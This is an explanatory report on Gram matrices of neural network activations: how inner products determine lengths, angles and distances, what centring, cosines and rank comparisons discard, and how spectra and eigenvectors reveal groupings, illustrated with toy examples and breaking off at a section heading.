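# Gram matrices of neural network features: what pairwise inner products reveal about a network and what they leave out

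## Feature vectors and the matrix of their inner products

A Gram matrix, named after the Danish mathematician Jørgen Pedersen Gram, is a square table of the inner products between every pair of vectors in a set. In neural network research, the vectors are usually a network's internal responses to inputs such as images or sentences. Each entry depends on the lengths of two response vectors and the angle between them. Machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists use the matrix to describe how a network arranges its inputs, and to compare networks whose individual units do not correspond one to one.

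### From an input to a feature vector

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last produces the network's output. A layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. In the most common design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One popular choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

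The feature vector of an input at a given layer is the list of activations that the input produces in the layer's d units, taken in a fixed order. The number d is the layer's width. The feature map φ takes each input to its feature vector, and it depends only on the weights up to and including that layer. In image networks, a layer's output is often a grid, which researchers flatten into a vector.

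For example, a layer with two ReLU units that takes a single number t as input might have the feature map φ(t) = (max(0, 1 − t), max(0, 1 + t)). The inputs −1, 0 and 1 then have the feature vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which are points in a plane with one axis per unit. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain regions in the same way: each neuron supplies an axis, each pattern of activity is a point, and the arrangement of the points characterises the representation.

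In this report, a feature vector is the raw list of activations, and its individual entries need not have a meaning a person could name. The word "feature" has other meanings in the field. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, identify three families of definition: gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, certain functions derived from the last hidden layer's inner products, and directions in activation space that each stand for some property of the input.

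### The matrix K and its basic properties

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (2, 0) and (1, 1), it is 2·1 + 0·1 = 2. For (2, 0) and (0, 2), it is 0 because the vectors are perpendicular. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which is 4 for (2, 0). The inner products among a set of vectors therefore determine the angles and distances between them.

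Now take n inputs and stack their feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. The Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The entry in row i and column j of K is the inner product of the feature vectors of inputs i and j. For the toy layer, K is:

| | t = −1 | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| t = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
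| t = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The Gram matrix K of n inputs has n rows and n columns, whatever the width of the layer. For example, a thousand images give a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at both a layer of 64 units and a layer of 4,096, so a researcher can compare the two matrices entry by entry. K is symmetric because the order of two vectors does not affect their inner product. It therefore has at most n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, or six for three inputs.

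A Gram matrix K has no negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of K is a nonzero list of n coefficients, one per input, that K only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives a one-line proof. Because each Kᵢⱼ is an inner product, the sum of all the products cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ, for any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, equals the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ). The sum therefore cannot be negative. If c is an eigenvector, the sum also equals its eigenvalue times the squared length of c, so the eigenvalue cannot be negative either. The paper calls a matrix with this property "positive definite"; *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) uses the more common "positive semidefinite", which makes clear that zero is allowed.

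The toy matrix has eigenvalues 6, 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue has eigenvector (1, −2, 1), because (2, 0) − 2·(1, 1) + (0, 2) = (0, 0). Three vectors in a plane always satisfy a linear relation like this one, so at least one eigenvalue must be zero. In general, a layer of width d gives K at most d eigenvalues above zero, however many inputs there are.

### The kernel and the probe set

A feature map φ assigns a vector to every possible input. The kernel is the function k(s, t) = φ(s)·φ(t), which gives the inner product for any pair of inputs. A Gram matrix is a table of the kernel's values on a finite set of inputs, the probe set. Hofmann and colleagues make this dependence on the inputs explicit by defining a Gram matrix as the matrix of a kernel "with respect to" particular inputs. "Kernel matrix" and "representational similarity matrix" are other names for the same table, although neuroscientists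 also use the second name for tables of other similarity measures.

A statement about K does not always hold for the kernel, as the toy layer shows. For inputs between −1 and 1, neither ReLU receives a negative sum, and the kernel is k(s, t) = 2 + 2st. Without the ReLUs, the layer's kernel is 2 + 2st for all inputs. The two layers therefore have the same Gram matrix on the probe set −1, 0, 1. If we add the input 2, however, the original layer responds with (0, 3) and the altered layer with (−1, 3), so the new diagonal entries are 9 and 10. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) warn of this problem in general form in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. Agreement on a finite probe set does not prove that two kernels agree everywhere, although one differing entry proves that they differ. The choice of probes can also hide or exaggerate a difference.

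### The other Gram matrix, XᵀX

The same matrix X has a second table of inner products. XᵀX has d rows and d columns, and it compares units: its entry for units a and b is the product of their activations, summed over all inputs. For the toy layer it is

| | unit 1 | unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 5 | 1 |
| unit 2 | 1 | 5 |

with eigenvalues 6 and 4. These are the non-zero eigenvalues of K, and the agreement is no accident. Suppose XXᵀu = λu with λ above zero. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ, and the result is XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. (Xᵀu cannot be zero, or λu would be zero too.) The argument runs equally well in reverse. In practice this means that someone with 10,000 images and a layer of 64 units can get every non-zero eigenvalue of a very large K from a table of 64 by 64. The squared entries of the two tables also have the same sum, 52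 in the toy case. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use a more general form of that equality to compare two networks.

Many readers will have met XᵀX first, because it is the "Gram matrix" of image style transfer. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, rendered a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the manner of several famous paintings. They used a convolutional network, in which each unit type, or filter, responds at every position of the image. For each pair of filters they multiplied the two responses at each position and added up the products over the whole image. In the notation above, the rows of X are positions within one picture, and the table has one row and one column per filter. Starting from white noise, they then adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the new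 picture's tables came close to the painting's at several layers and its activations at one higher layer came close to the photograph's. Summing over positions throws away where anything was, and so the tables capture texture and leave out the global arrangement of the scene. (Gatys and his co-authors also use "feature map" for the grid of responses from one filter, which has nothing to do with φ.)

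The two tables lose different information. Reordering the rows of X leaves XᵀX unchanged but reorders the rows and columns of K. Rotating the axes leaves K unchanged but can change XᵀX. For example, rotating the toy layer's axes by 45 degrees gives the feature vectors (1.41, −1.41), (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 1.41). Their inner products are still those in the first table, but XᵀX now has 6 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀX is therefore the table to use for finding which units fire together, and K for finding which inputs the layer represents similarly.

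### Where the practice comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from kernel methods, a family of machine-learning techniques that became popular around the turn of the century. Analyzing a network starts with feature vectors and computes their inner products, whereas a researcher using a kernel method picks the kernel first and may never write down a feature vector. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that assigns a new input to whichever of two classes has the nearer mean in feature space. The rule uses only the average kernel value between the new input and the members of each class, plus a constant computed from kernel values, so it can be applied without computing the feature vectors.

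The "kernel trick", which computes inner products with a kernel function instead of explicit feature vectors, allows feature spaces that no actual layer could have. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), gives a Gram matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive for any number of distinct inputs. A layer of width d gives a Gram matrix with at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so the Gaussian kernel's feature space must have infinitely many dimensions. Any function whose Gram matrices never have a negative eigenvalue is the inner product of some feature map. Researchers choose the kernel in classical kernel methods, but in a neural network the feature map is learned and can be inspected, so they can measure the kernel.

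The practice of comparing systems through tables of pairwise relations has roots in psychology, where researchers had long used people's judgements of similarity to infer how the mind arranges colours, shapes or words. Much of this work rests on what Roger Shepard called "second-order isomorphism", the idea that similarities among internal representations mirror similarities among the things they represent, even if the representations don't resemble those things. Laakso and Cottrell applied a version of this idea to artificial networks in 1998. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* they argued that neural representations should be compared through the distances between them, and tried the method on networks that had learned the same categorisation task from differently encoded inputs.

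The approach became widely used in neuroscience after Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini published *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded cell or brain-scan voxel. The same problem arises when comparing the brains of two people or two species. They therefore computed, separately for each system, the dissimilarity between its responses to every pair of stimuli, and then compared the resulting tables. This method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), usually uses dissimilarities instead of inner products, often one minus the correlation between two response patterns.

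### Why compare pairs of inputs

A researcher can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, so the poor resolution of brain scans is no reason to use such a table here, but the correspondence problem remains. If two units in the same ordinary layer swap positions and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but two entries in each of that layer's feature vectors trade places. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of methods for comparing networks, that the numbering of neurons is generally arbitrary. Two networks may also differ in width, in which case their units cannot be matched one-to-one.

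Even with the best reordering, most units in one network may have no close counterpart in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differed in their random seeds. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, then subtracted the best correlation obtainable after randomly rotating the other layer's axes. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium model, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5, so most neurons in that model had no close counterpart by this measure. The threshold is a convention, as they acknowledge, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the baseline affects comparisons between models of different sizes. *From Plato to Aristotle* also reviews work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that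 re-express activations through a large set of learned directions. Separate training runs share only part of these directions, and the ones that rarely match lie mostly in lower-dimensional subspaces that do recur. This suggests that some of the structure common to two runs belongs to groups of directions and can't be found by matching directions one at a time.

Inputs can be matched across networks. A researcher can show the same two photographs, one of a dog and one of a lorry, to any two vision networks, and the entry for that pair has the same meaning in both Gram matrices. Kornblith and colleagues based their comparison method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), on this fact.

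K stays the same when the units are renumbered, which is harmless, but it also stays the same under any rotation of the axes, which may change properties that matter. For example, the rotated toy vectors above include an activation of −1.41, which no ReLU unit can produce. Klabunde and colleagues give another example, word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". These axes are useful because of the opposites they connect, and a rotation destroys that alignment.

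K can be examined for what it reveals about a network's internal geometry and about its function, meaning its input-output behaviour. The geometric question is which lengths, angles and groupings among the representations can be read from K, and which facts about the layer are lost. K does not determine the function, because it contains no information about the readout, the weights that turn the layer's feature vectors into an output. The toy network has the same Gram matrix whether it subtracts its first unit from its second, which gives outputs of −2, 0 and 2 for −1, 0 and 1, or adds the two units, which gives 2 every time. A shared function does not guarantee a shared matrix either, since Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth construct representations that serve the same tasks equally well but have different inner products.

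## How inner products determine lengths, angles, distances and shape

A Gram matrix lists only inner products, but simple arithmetic turns them into lengths, angles and distances. Write xᵢ for the feature vector of input i. The diagonal of K holds the squared lengths, so the length of xᵢ is √Kᵢᵢ. The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the cosine is Kᵢⱼ / √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ). The squared distance comes from multiplying out the squared length of the difference:

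‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ·xᵢ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ + xⱼ·xⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

These formulas use only the entries of K, so a researcher who kept K and deleted the activations X could still compute every length, angle and distance.

Suppose a layer of two units gives the inputs a, b and c the feature vectors (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4). Then K is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| b | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

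The diagonal gives lengths of 3, 5 and 4 for a, b and c. The cosine between a and b is 9/(3·5) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, and a and c are perpendicular. The squared distances are 9 + 25 − 18 = 16 between a and b, 25 + 16 − 32 = 9 between b and c, and 9 + 16 − 0 = 25 between a and c. The three points therefore form a triangle with sides 4, 3 and 5 and a right angle at b. This is a different right angle from the one between the vectors a and c, because cosines measure angles at the origin, where every activation is zero.

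### Equal Gram matrices mean equal shape

An orthogonal transformation of the features leaves K unchanged. If Q is the matrix of a rotation or reflection, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, if two layers of the same width have the same Gram matrix on the same inputs, some orthogonal transformation maps one layer's feature vectors onto the other's.

To prove it, let the two sets be x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, and let Q send each weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to the sum c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ with the same weights. A vector can be a weighted sum of the xᵢ in several ways, so we must check that Q sends it to only one vector. Both sums have the same squared length, the total of all the products cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ. If two lists of weights give the same x-sum, their difference gives an x-sum of length zero. The difference then also gives a y-sum of length zero, so the two lists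 give the same y-sum. Q also preserves the length of every sum, so by the distance identity it preserves inner products too.

So far this defines Q only on the span of the xᵢ, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. The span of the yᵢ has the same dimension, so the same number of perpendicular directions remain outside each span. Q can send one set of leftover directions to the other in any way that keeps them perpendicular and of unit length. The completed Q is an orthogonal transformation that sends each xᵢ to yᵢ. As Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out, the inner products determine Q only on the span, so a thousand inputs to a layer of 4,096 units leave Q undetermined in at least 3,096 dimensions.

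*Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) describes how to find Q, a task known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. With inputs as the rows of X and Y, one computes the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and takes Q = UVᵀ. This choice brings XQ as close to Y as any orthogonal transformation can, and XQ equals Y if and only if the Gram matrices of X and Y are equal.

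When two layers have different widths, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) appends columns of zeros to the narrower layer's X until the widths match. The zeros don't change any inner product, so the proof still applies. For example, a layer of three units with the feature vectors (1.8, 2.4, 0), (1.8, 2.4, 4) and (0, 0, 4) has the same K as the two-unit layer above. Its vectors lie in a tilted plane through the origin, and a rotation carries the two-unit layer's padded vectors, (3, 0, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0), onto them. If a layer of 64 units and one of 4,096 have the same Gram matrix, the wider layer's responses to those inputs occupy at most 64 dimensions.

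K loses very few of the numbers needed to describe the features. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so for 10,000 inputs and 64 units K loses 2,016 numbers out of 640,000, plus the choice between a shape and its mirror image. But the lost numbers include the directions of the unit axes, which matter to anyone who studies single neurons.

### Rebuilding coordinates from K

We can construct a set of points with the right shape from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Because K is symmetric, K = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues. None of the eigenvalues is negative, so we can take their square roots and set X̂ = UΛ^½. Then X̂X̂ᵀ = UΛUᵀ = K. Each row of X̂ holds the new coordinates of one input. Columns that belong to zero eigenvalues contain only zeros, so we can drop them.

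For the triangle, the eigenvalues are about 38.9, 11.1 and 0, so two coordinates per vector are enough. The rebuilt vectors are (1.49, 2.60), (4.96, 0.61) and (3.47, −1.99). Their coordinates differ from those of the original vectors, but their lengths are still 3, 5 and 4, and the distances between them are still 4, 3 and 5. Flipping the sign of an eigenvector gives a mirror image with the same K.

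### From distances back to inner products

K determines the distances, but the distances do not determine K. Suppose the first unit's activation rises by 1 for every input, so that the feature vectors become (4, 0), (4, 4) and (1, 4). The triangle has moved without changing shape. The table compares the original vectors with these shifted ones and with the vectors that remain after subtracting the mean, (2, 2.67):

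| | Original | First unit + 1 | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K for a, a | 9 | 16 | 8.11 |
| K for b, b | 25 | 32 | 2.78 |
| K for c, c | 16 | 17 | 5.78 |
| K for a, b | 9 | 16 | −2.56 |
| K for b, c | 16 | 20 | −0.22 |
| K for a, c | 0 | 4 | −5.56 |
| Distance a to b | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance b to c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance a to c | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Shifting the first unit changes every entry of K and reduces the angle between a and c from 90 to about 76 degrees. Only the distances between inputs stay the same. They don't include each input's distance from the origin, which is its length. Rearranging the distance identity gives Kᵢⱼ = ½(Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − Dᵢⱼ), where Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance, so the distances and lengths together determine K. A Gram matrix for n inputs therefore contains the same information as the distances among n + 1 points, the inputs plus the origin.

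If the lengths are unknown, we must choose an origin. Dokmanić and colleagues first place it at one of the points, say input 1. The squared lengths are then the squared distances from that point, and the formula becomes Kᵢⱼ = ½(D₁ᵢ + D₁ⱼ − Dᵢⱼ). This choice singles out input 1 arbitrarily, and the usual alternative is to place the origin at the mean of all the points.

The centring matrix J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ does this job, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. JX is X with the mean feature vector subtracted from every row. In matrix form the distance identity reads

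D = r1ᵀ + 1rᵀ − 2K,

where r is the column of squared lengths Kᵢᵢ. Centring a column of equal numbers leaves only zeros, so J1 = 0 and 1ᵀJ = 0. Multiplying D by J on both sides therefore removes the first two terms:

JDJ = −2JKJ, and so −½JDJ = JKJ = (JX)(JX)ᵀ.

The right-hand side is the centred Gram matrix, computed from distances alone. For each entry, the formula takes Dᵢⱼ, subtracts the mean of row i and the mean of column j, adds the mean of all entries of D, and multiplies the result by −½. In the triangle example, the entry for a with itself is −½(0 − 13.67 − 13.67 + 11.11) = 8.11, as in the last column of the table. *Open research areas in distance geometry* (2016) derives the same formula for points whose mean is already zero.

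### Classical multidimensional scaling

Classical multidimensional scaling combines the last two procedures. It takes a table D of squared distances, computes −½JDJ, finds the eigenvectors, and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue to get coordinates. For a two-dimensional picture, one keeps only the two largest eigenvalues. Torgerson introduced the method to psychometrics in 1952, for objects that had measured dissimilarities but no coordinates. Dokmanić and colleagues applied it to train times between five Swiss cities, such as 33 minutes from Lausanne to Geneva and 158 from Geneva to Zürich. After they rotated and scaled the output, the cities fell close to their places on the map, even though trains differ in speed and tracks are not straight.

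When the method is applied to the distances between a layer's feature vectors, it gives the same picture as principal component analysis, which projects the centred vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. Dropping eigenvalues here can shrink distances but not increase them, so two inputs that are close together in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the layer.

Some tables of dissimilarities cannot be the distances between any set of points. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (2021) calls a table a Euclidean distance matrix only if points in some number of dimensions produce it. For example, suppose one item is at distance 1 from each of three others, which are all at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but the first item would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of the others, which is impossible.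 With the first item as origin, the formula for Kᵢⱼ gives the other three a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2, 2 and −1, and because the coordinates are scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues, the negative one rules out real coordinates. Euclidean distances between feature vectors never produce a negative eigenvalue, but people's similarity ratings and other dissimilarity measures can.

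### What common variants of K discard

Researchers often replace K with a related table that contains less information. The centred matrix JKJ loses the mean feature vector, and therefore the layer's position relative to the origin. For the triangle, centring changes the cosine between a and b from 0.6 to −0.54, so a reported cosine means little unless the researcher also states whether the features were centred first. The centred matrix contains the same information as the distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, uses this fact to connect two separately developed methods of comparing networks.

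A table of cosines omits the vectors' lengths. If a moved from (3, 0) to (30, 0), every cosine would stay the same, but the distance from a to b would rise from 4 to about 27. Losing the lengths is serious if later layers use them, for instance as a sign of confidence, but harmless if they reflect only something like image contrast.

The correlation-based dissimilarities common in representational similarity analysis subtract a different mean, each pattern's own average over units, before taking the cosine. K does not determine the result, because this average depends on the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12), which has no variation across units left to correlate. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) do not subtract this average, because a neuron that reads the whole population could use it, for example to judge how intense a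 stimulus is.

Many studies compare two tables of distances by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 therefore counts as identical to a nearly equilateral one with sides 10, 11 and 12 if the sides come in the same order. With hundreds of inputs, the order constrains the shape far more tightly than with three. Rank-based comparisons are also hard to analyse mathematically, so Williams leaves them out.

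### The choice of inner product

All of these results assume the ordinary dot product, in which every unit's activation counts equally. If we double the first unit's activations, the feature vectors become (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 4), and the sides of the triangle change from 4, 3 and 5 to 4, 6 and about 7.2. In general, an invertible matrix A turns X into XA and K into XAAᵀXᵀ. We would get the same new matrix by keeping the original feature vectors and replacing the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ with the weighted inner product xᵢAAᵀxⱼᵀ, where xᵢ is a row vector. The two inner products agree on all vectors only if AAᵀ is the identity, which means A is orthogonal.

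The main argument against the dot product is that the next layer can often undo A, so the network computes the same outputs with a different K. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such maps into a small image classifier and cancelled them in the weights that followed. When the map stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, about 37% of images changed nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, while every prediction stayed the same. Cain concludes that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates. However, Cain chose the maps, and the experiment does not show that separate training runs differ by maps of this kind.

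Kornblith and colleagues argue that stretching a network's activations changes what it learns, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along directions of large variation. They argue that rotating the activations has no such effect if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. In their experiments, networks that started from different random weights developed similar large principal components, which dominate the distances between the activations for different inputs. They add that these distances are useful in practice, citing the success of style transfer.

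They also prove that a measure that ignores all invertible maps can fail to distinguish between layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, its feature vectors are usually linearly independent, and some invertible map carries them onto any other independent set of the same size, so the measure must give all such layers the same score. Whitening, which Cain suggests as a standard choice of coordinates, has a similar problem. It rescales the centred feature vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which turns the 3-4-5 triangle, or any three points of a two-unit layer that are not on a line, into an equilateral triangle. Whitening is informative only when there are many more inputs than units, and even then it gives directions of tiny variation as much weight as those of the largest variation. As a compromise, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in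 *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use a setting between 0 and 1 that moves gradually from full whitening to centring alone.

The strength of the case for dot products depends on where in the network the vectors come from. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, examine transformers, the design behind most language models. Each attention head in a transformer computes "query" and "key" vectors, and the standard version uses only the inner products between a query and a key. Doubling every key and halving every query therefore leaves the output unchanged but multiplies the Gram matrix of the keys by four. More general maps that preserve the output can also change the angles between keys, so a Gram matrix of keys describes one particular set of weights. These changes do not affect the residual stream, the running vector that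 each layer takes as input and adds to, so this argument does not count against dot products there.

Yao and colleagues accept that training yields one particular set of weights and that its geometry is a fact about that network. They say that anyone who draws a wider conclusion must first show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which seems right. The principal components that Kornblith and colleagues compared are evidence of such stability in image classifiers, but they do not establish it for every layer of every network design.

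In brain recordings, noise is a more definite reason to prefer one inner product. If every measurement channel has independent noise of equal size, the ordinary distance between two patterns determines how reliably an observer could tell them apart. Real channels have unequal and correlated noise, so Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte first rescale the data by the estimated noise covariance, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. An artificial network usually gives the same response every time it receives the same input, so it has no noise covariance to use.

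Several groups have looked for a better inner product for language models, with mixed evidence. One proposal, the causal inner product, makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that later work weakened the support for it, because even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a practical benefit, since its sparse autoencoders found meaningful features in a model's unembedding matrix (one output vector per vocabulary item) only after whitening. That result concerns weights, and the evidence for it is mostly examples of the features.

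*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an "atomic" inner product and tests it on the representations of 128 entities from the Wikidata database. Under the dot product, the angles between these representations consistently differed from 90 degrees across models and layers, and the new inner product brought them close to 90. A large mean vector shared by all the representations would also push the angles away from 90 degrees, and simply subtracting the mean would remove it. Random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence that an inner product captures meaning.

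### Inputs outside the probe set

The orthogonal transformation Q is guaranteed to relate two layers only on the tested inputs. It can fail on others, as it did for the two toy layers that matched at −1, 0 and 1 but not at 2.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that if two layers' kernels agree on every pair of possible inputs, a single Q maps the first layer's response to the second's for every input. They choose inputs whose feature vectors span the first layer's responses, obtain Q from them, and then show that the same Q works for any other input x. This last step uses the inner products of x's feature vector with those of the chosen inputs and with itself. A finite Gram matrix lacks these entries for an untested x, so even a probe set whose features span the space yields only a candidate for Q.

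The conclusion extends to x if we also assume that each layer's response to x is a weighted sum of its responses to the probe inputs, with the same weights for both layers. This holds for layers that only multiply the input by a matrix, provided that the probe inputs span the input space. For example, if x is 2 times one probe input minus another, each layer's response to x is 2 times its response to the first minus its response to the second. ReLUs break this rule, which is why the toy layers diverged.

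If the probe inputs are a large random sample, agreement between the Gram matrices suggests that the layers will treat most further inputs from the same source alike. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of input. Two vision models could have matching Gram matrices on photographs but differ on line drawings, so Yao and colleagues treat any claim that two representations match as a claim about a particular distribution of inputs.

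## Reading a single Gram matrix

A single Gram matrix can show how a layer groups or orders its inputs. Take four photographs, two of dogs and two of lorries, whose feature vectors all have length 1:

| | dog 1 | dog 2 | lorry 1 | lorry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| lorry 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| lorry 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The large numbers form two square blocks along the diagonal. Each block is a group of inputs that the layer treats alike.

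Blocks are visible only if the inputs are in a suitable order. In the order dog, lorry, dog, lorry, the same numbers make a checkerboard. A random order of a thousand images would hide the groups. Researchers usually sort the inputs by known categories, but this mainly reveals groups they already had in mind.

### The spectrum and its eigenvectors

An eigenvector of K has one entry per input, so we can read it as a pattern over the inputs. Reordering the inputs reorders its entries and leaves its eigenvalue alone, so eigenvectors can reveal groups without any sorting. The photographs give four patterns:

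| Eigenvalue | dog 1 | dog 2 | lorry 1 | lorry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The constant pattern comes from the mean feature vector. The pattern with eigenvalue 1.6 separates dogs from lorries, and the remaining two separate the members of each pair.

The eigenvalues of K form its spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the inputs' squared coordinates along one direction in feature space. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of K's diagonal, which is the total squared length of the feature vectors (4 in this example). Centring removes the constant pattern and leaves eigenvalues of 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the contrast between dogs and lorries accounts for 80% of the variance. Centring leaves the other eigenvectors unchanged here only because the constant pattern was an eigenvector. In most matrices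 it is not, and centring changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues.

Eigenvalues also depend on how many inputs of each kind the researcher chose. Suppose ten dogs have inner products of 0.8 with one another, two lorries have an inner product of 0.8, and every dog is perpendicular to every lorry. The largest eigenvalue of the dog block is then 1 + 9·0.8 = 8.2, and that of the lorry block is 1.8, although the layer groups both kinds equally tightly.

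### The participation ratio

The participation ratio condenses the spectrum into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes this ratio as a continuous analogue of a matrix's rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 if only one eigenvalue is non-zero, and it equals the rank if all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. We can compute it without finding any eigenvalues, because the numerator is the square of the sum of K's diagonal entries and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all its entries. For the photographs, the ratio is 16/6.64, or about 2.4, before centring and about 1.5 afterwards.

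The participation ratio can be much lower than the number of directions that a network uses. A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 10 and ten eigenvalues of 1 has a ratio of 400/110, or about 3.6, even though the features vary along eleven directions. Squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones more weight, so a low ratio can coexist with many low-variance directions that later layers need.

### Twelve months on a circle

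Inputs can also form a sequence or a cycle, with no separate groups. Number the months from 1 to 12 and suppose that a layer gives them the Gram matrix

Kᵢⱼ = cos(2π(i − j)/12).

January's row starts at 1 for January, falls through 0.87, 0.5 and 0 to −1 for July, and then climbs back to 0.87 for December. Each of the other rows contains the same numbers, shifted so that the 1 is on the diagonal. The matrix has a bright band along the diagonal instead of blocks, and the band reappears in the top-right and bottom-left corners, which hold the inner product of December and January.

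If θᵢ is the angle 2πi/12, then cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ, so the matrix is K = ccᵀ + ssᵀ, where c is the column of the twelve cosines and s the column of the twelve sines. These columns are perpendicular and each has squared length 6, so Kc = 6c and Ks = 6s. Two eigenvalues are therefore 6, and the other ten are zero because K is built from only two columns. The participation ratio is 12²/(36 + 36) = 2.

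The same identity gives month i the feature vector (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), up to rotation and reflection, so the months lie on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees.

When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. For example, a pair of patterns that peak in January and April fits K just as well as a pair that peak in February and May. The software returns one of these pairs arbitrarily, so an analyst who plotted a single pattern would have no basis for naming it "winter".

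Any symmetric matrix whose rows are shifted copies of one another in this way has sine and cosine patterns as eigenvectors. Patterns that complete two or more cycles a year can also have non-zero eigenvalues. If we add 0.25·cos(4π(i − j)/12) to each entry, the non-zero eigenvalues become 6, 6, 1.5 and 1.5, and the participation ratio rises to about 2.9. The months then lie on a closed loop that bends out of the plane, although a plot of the two leading directions still shows a circle.

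### Circles and curves in language models

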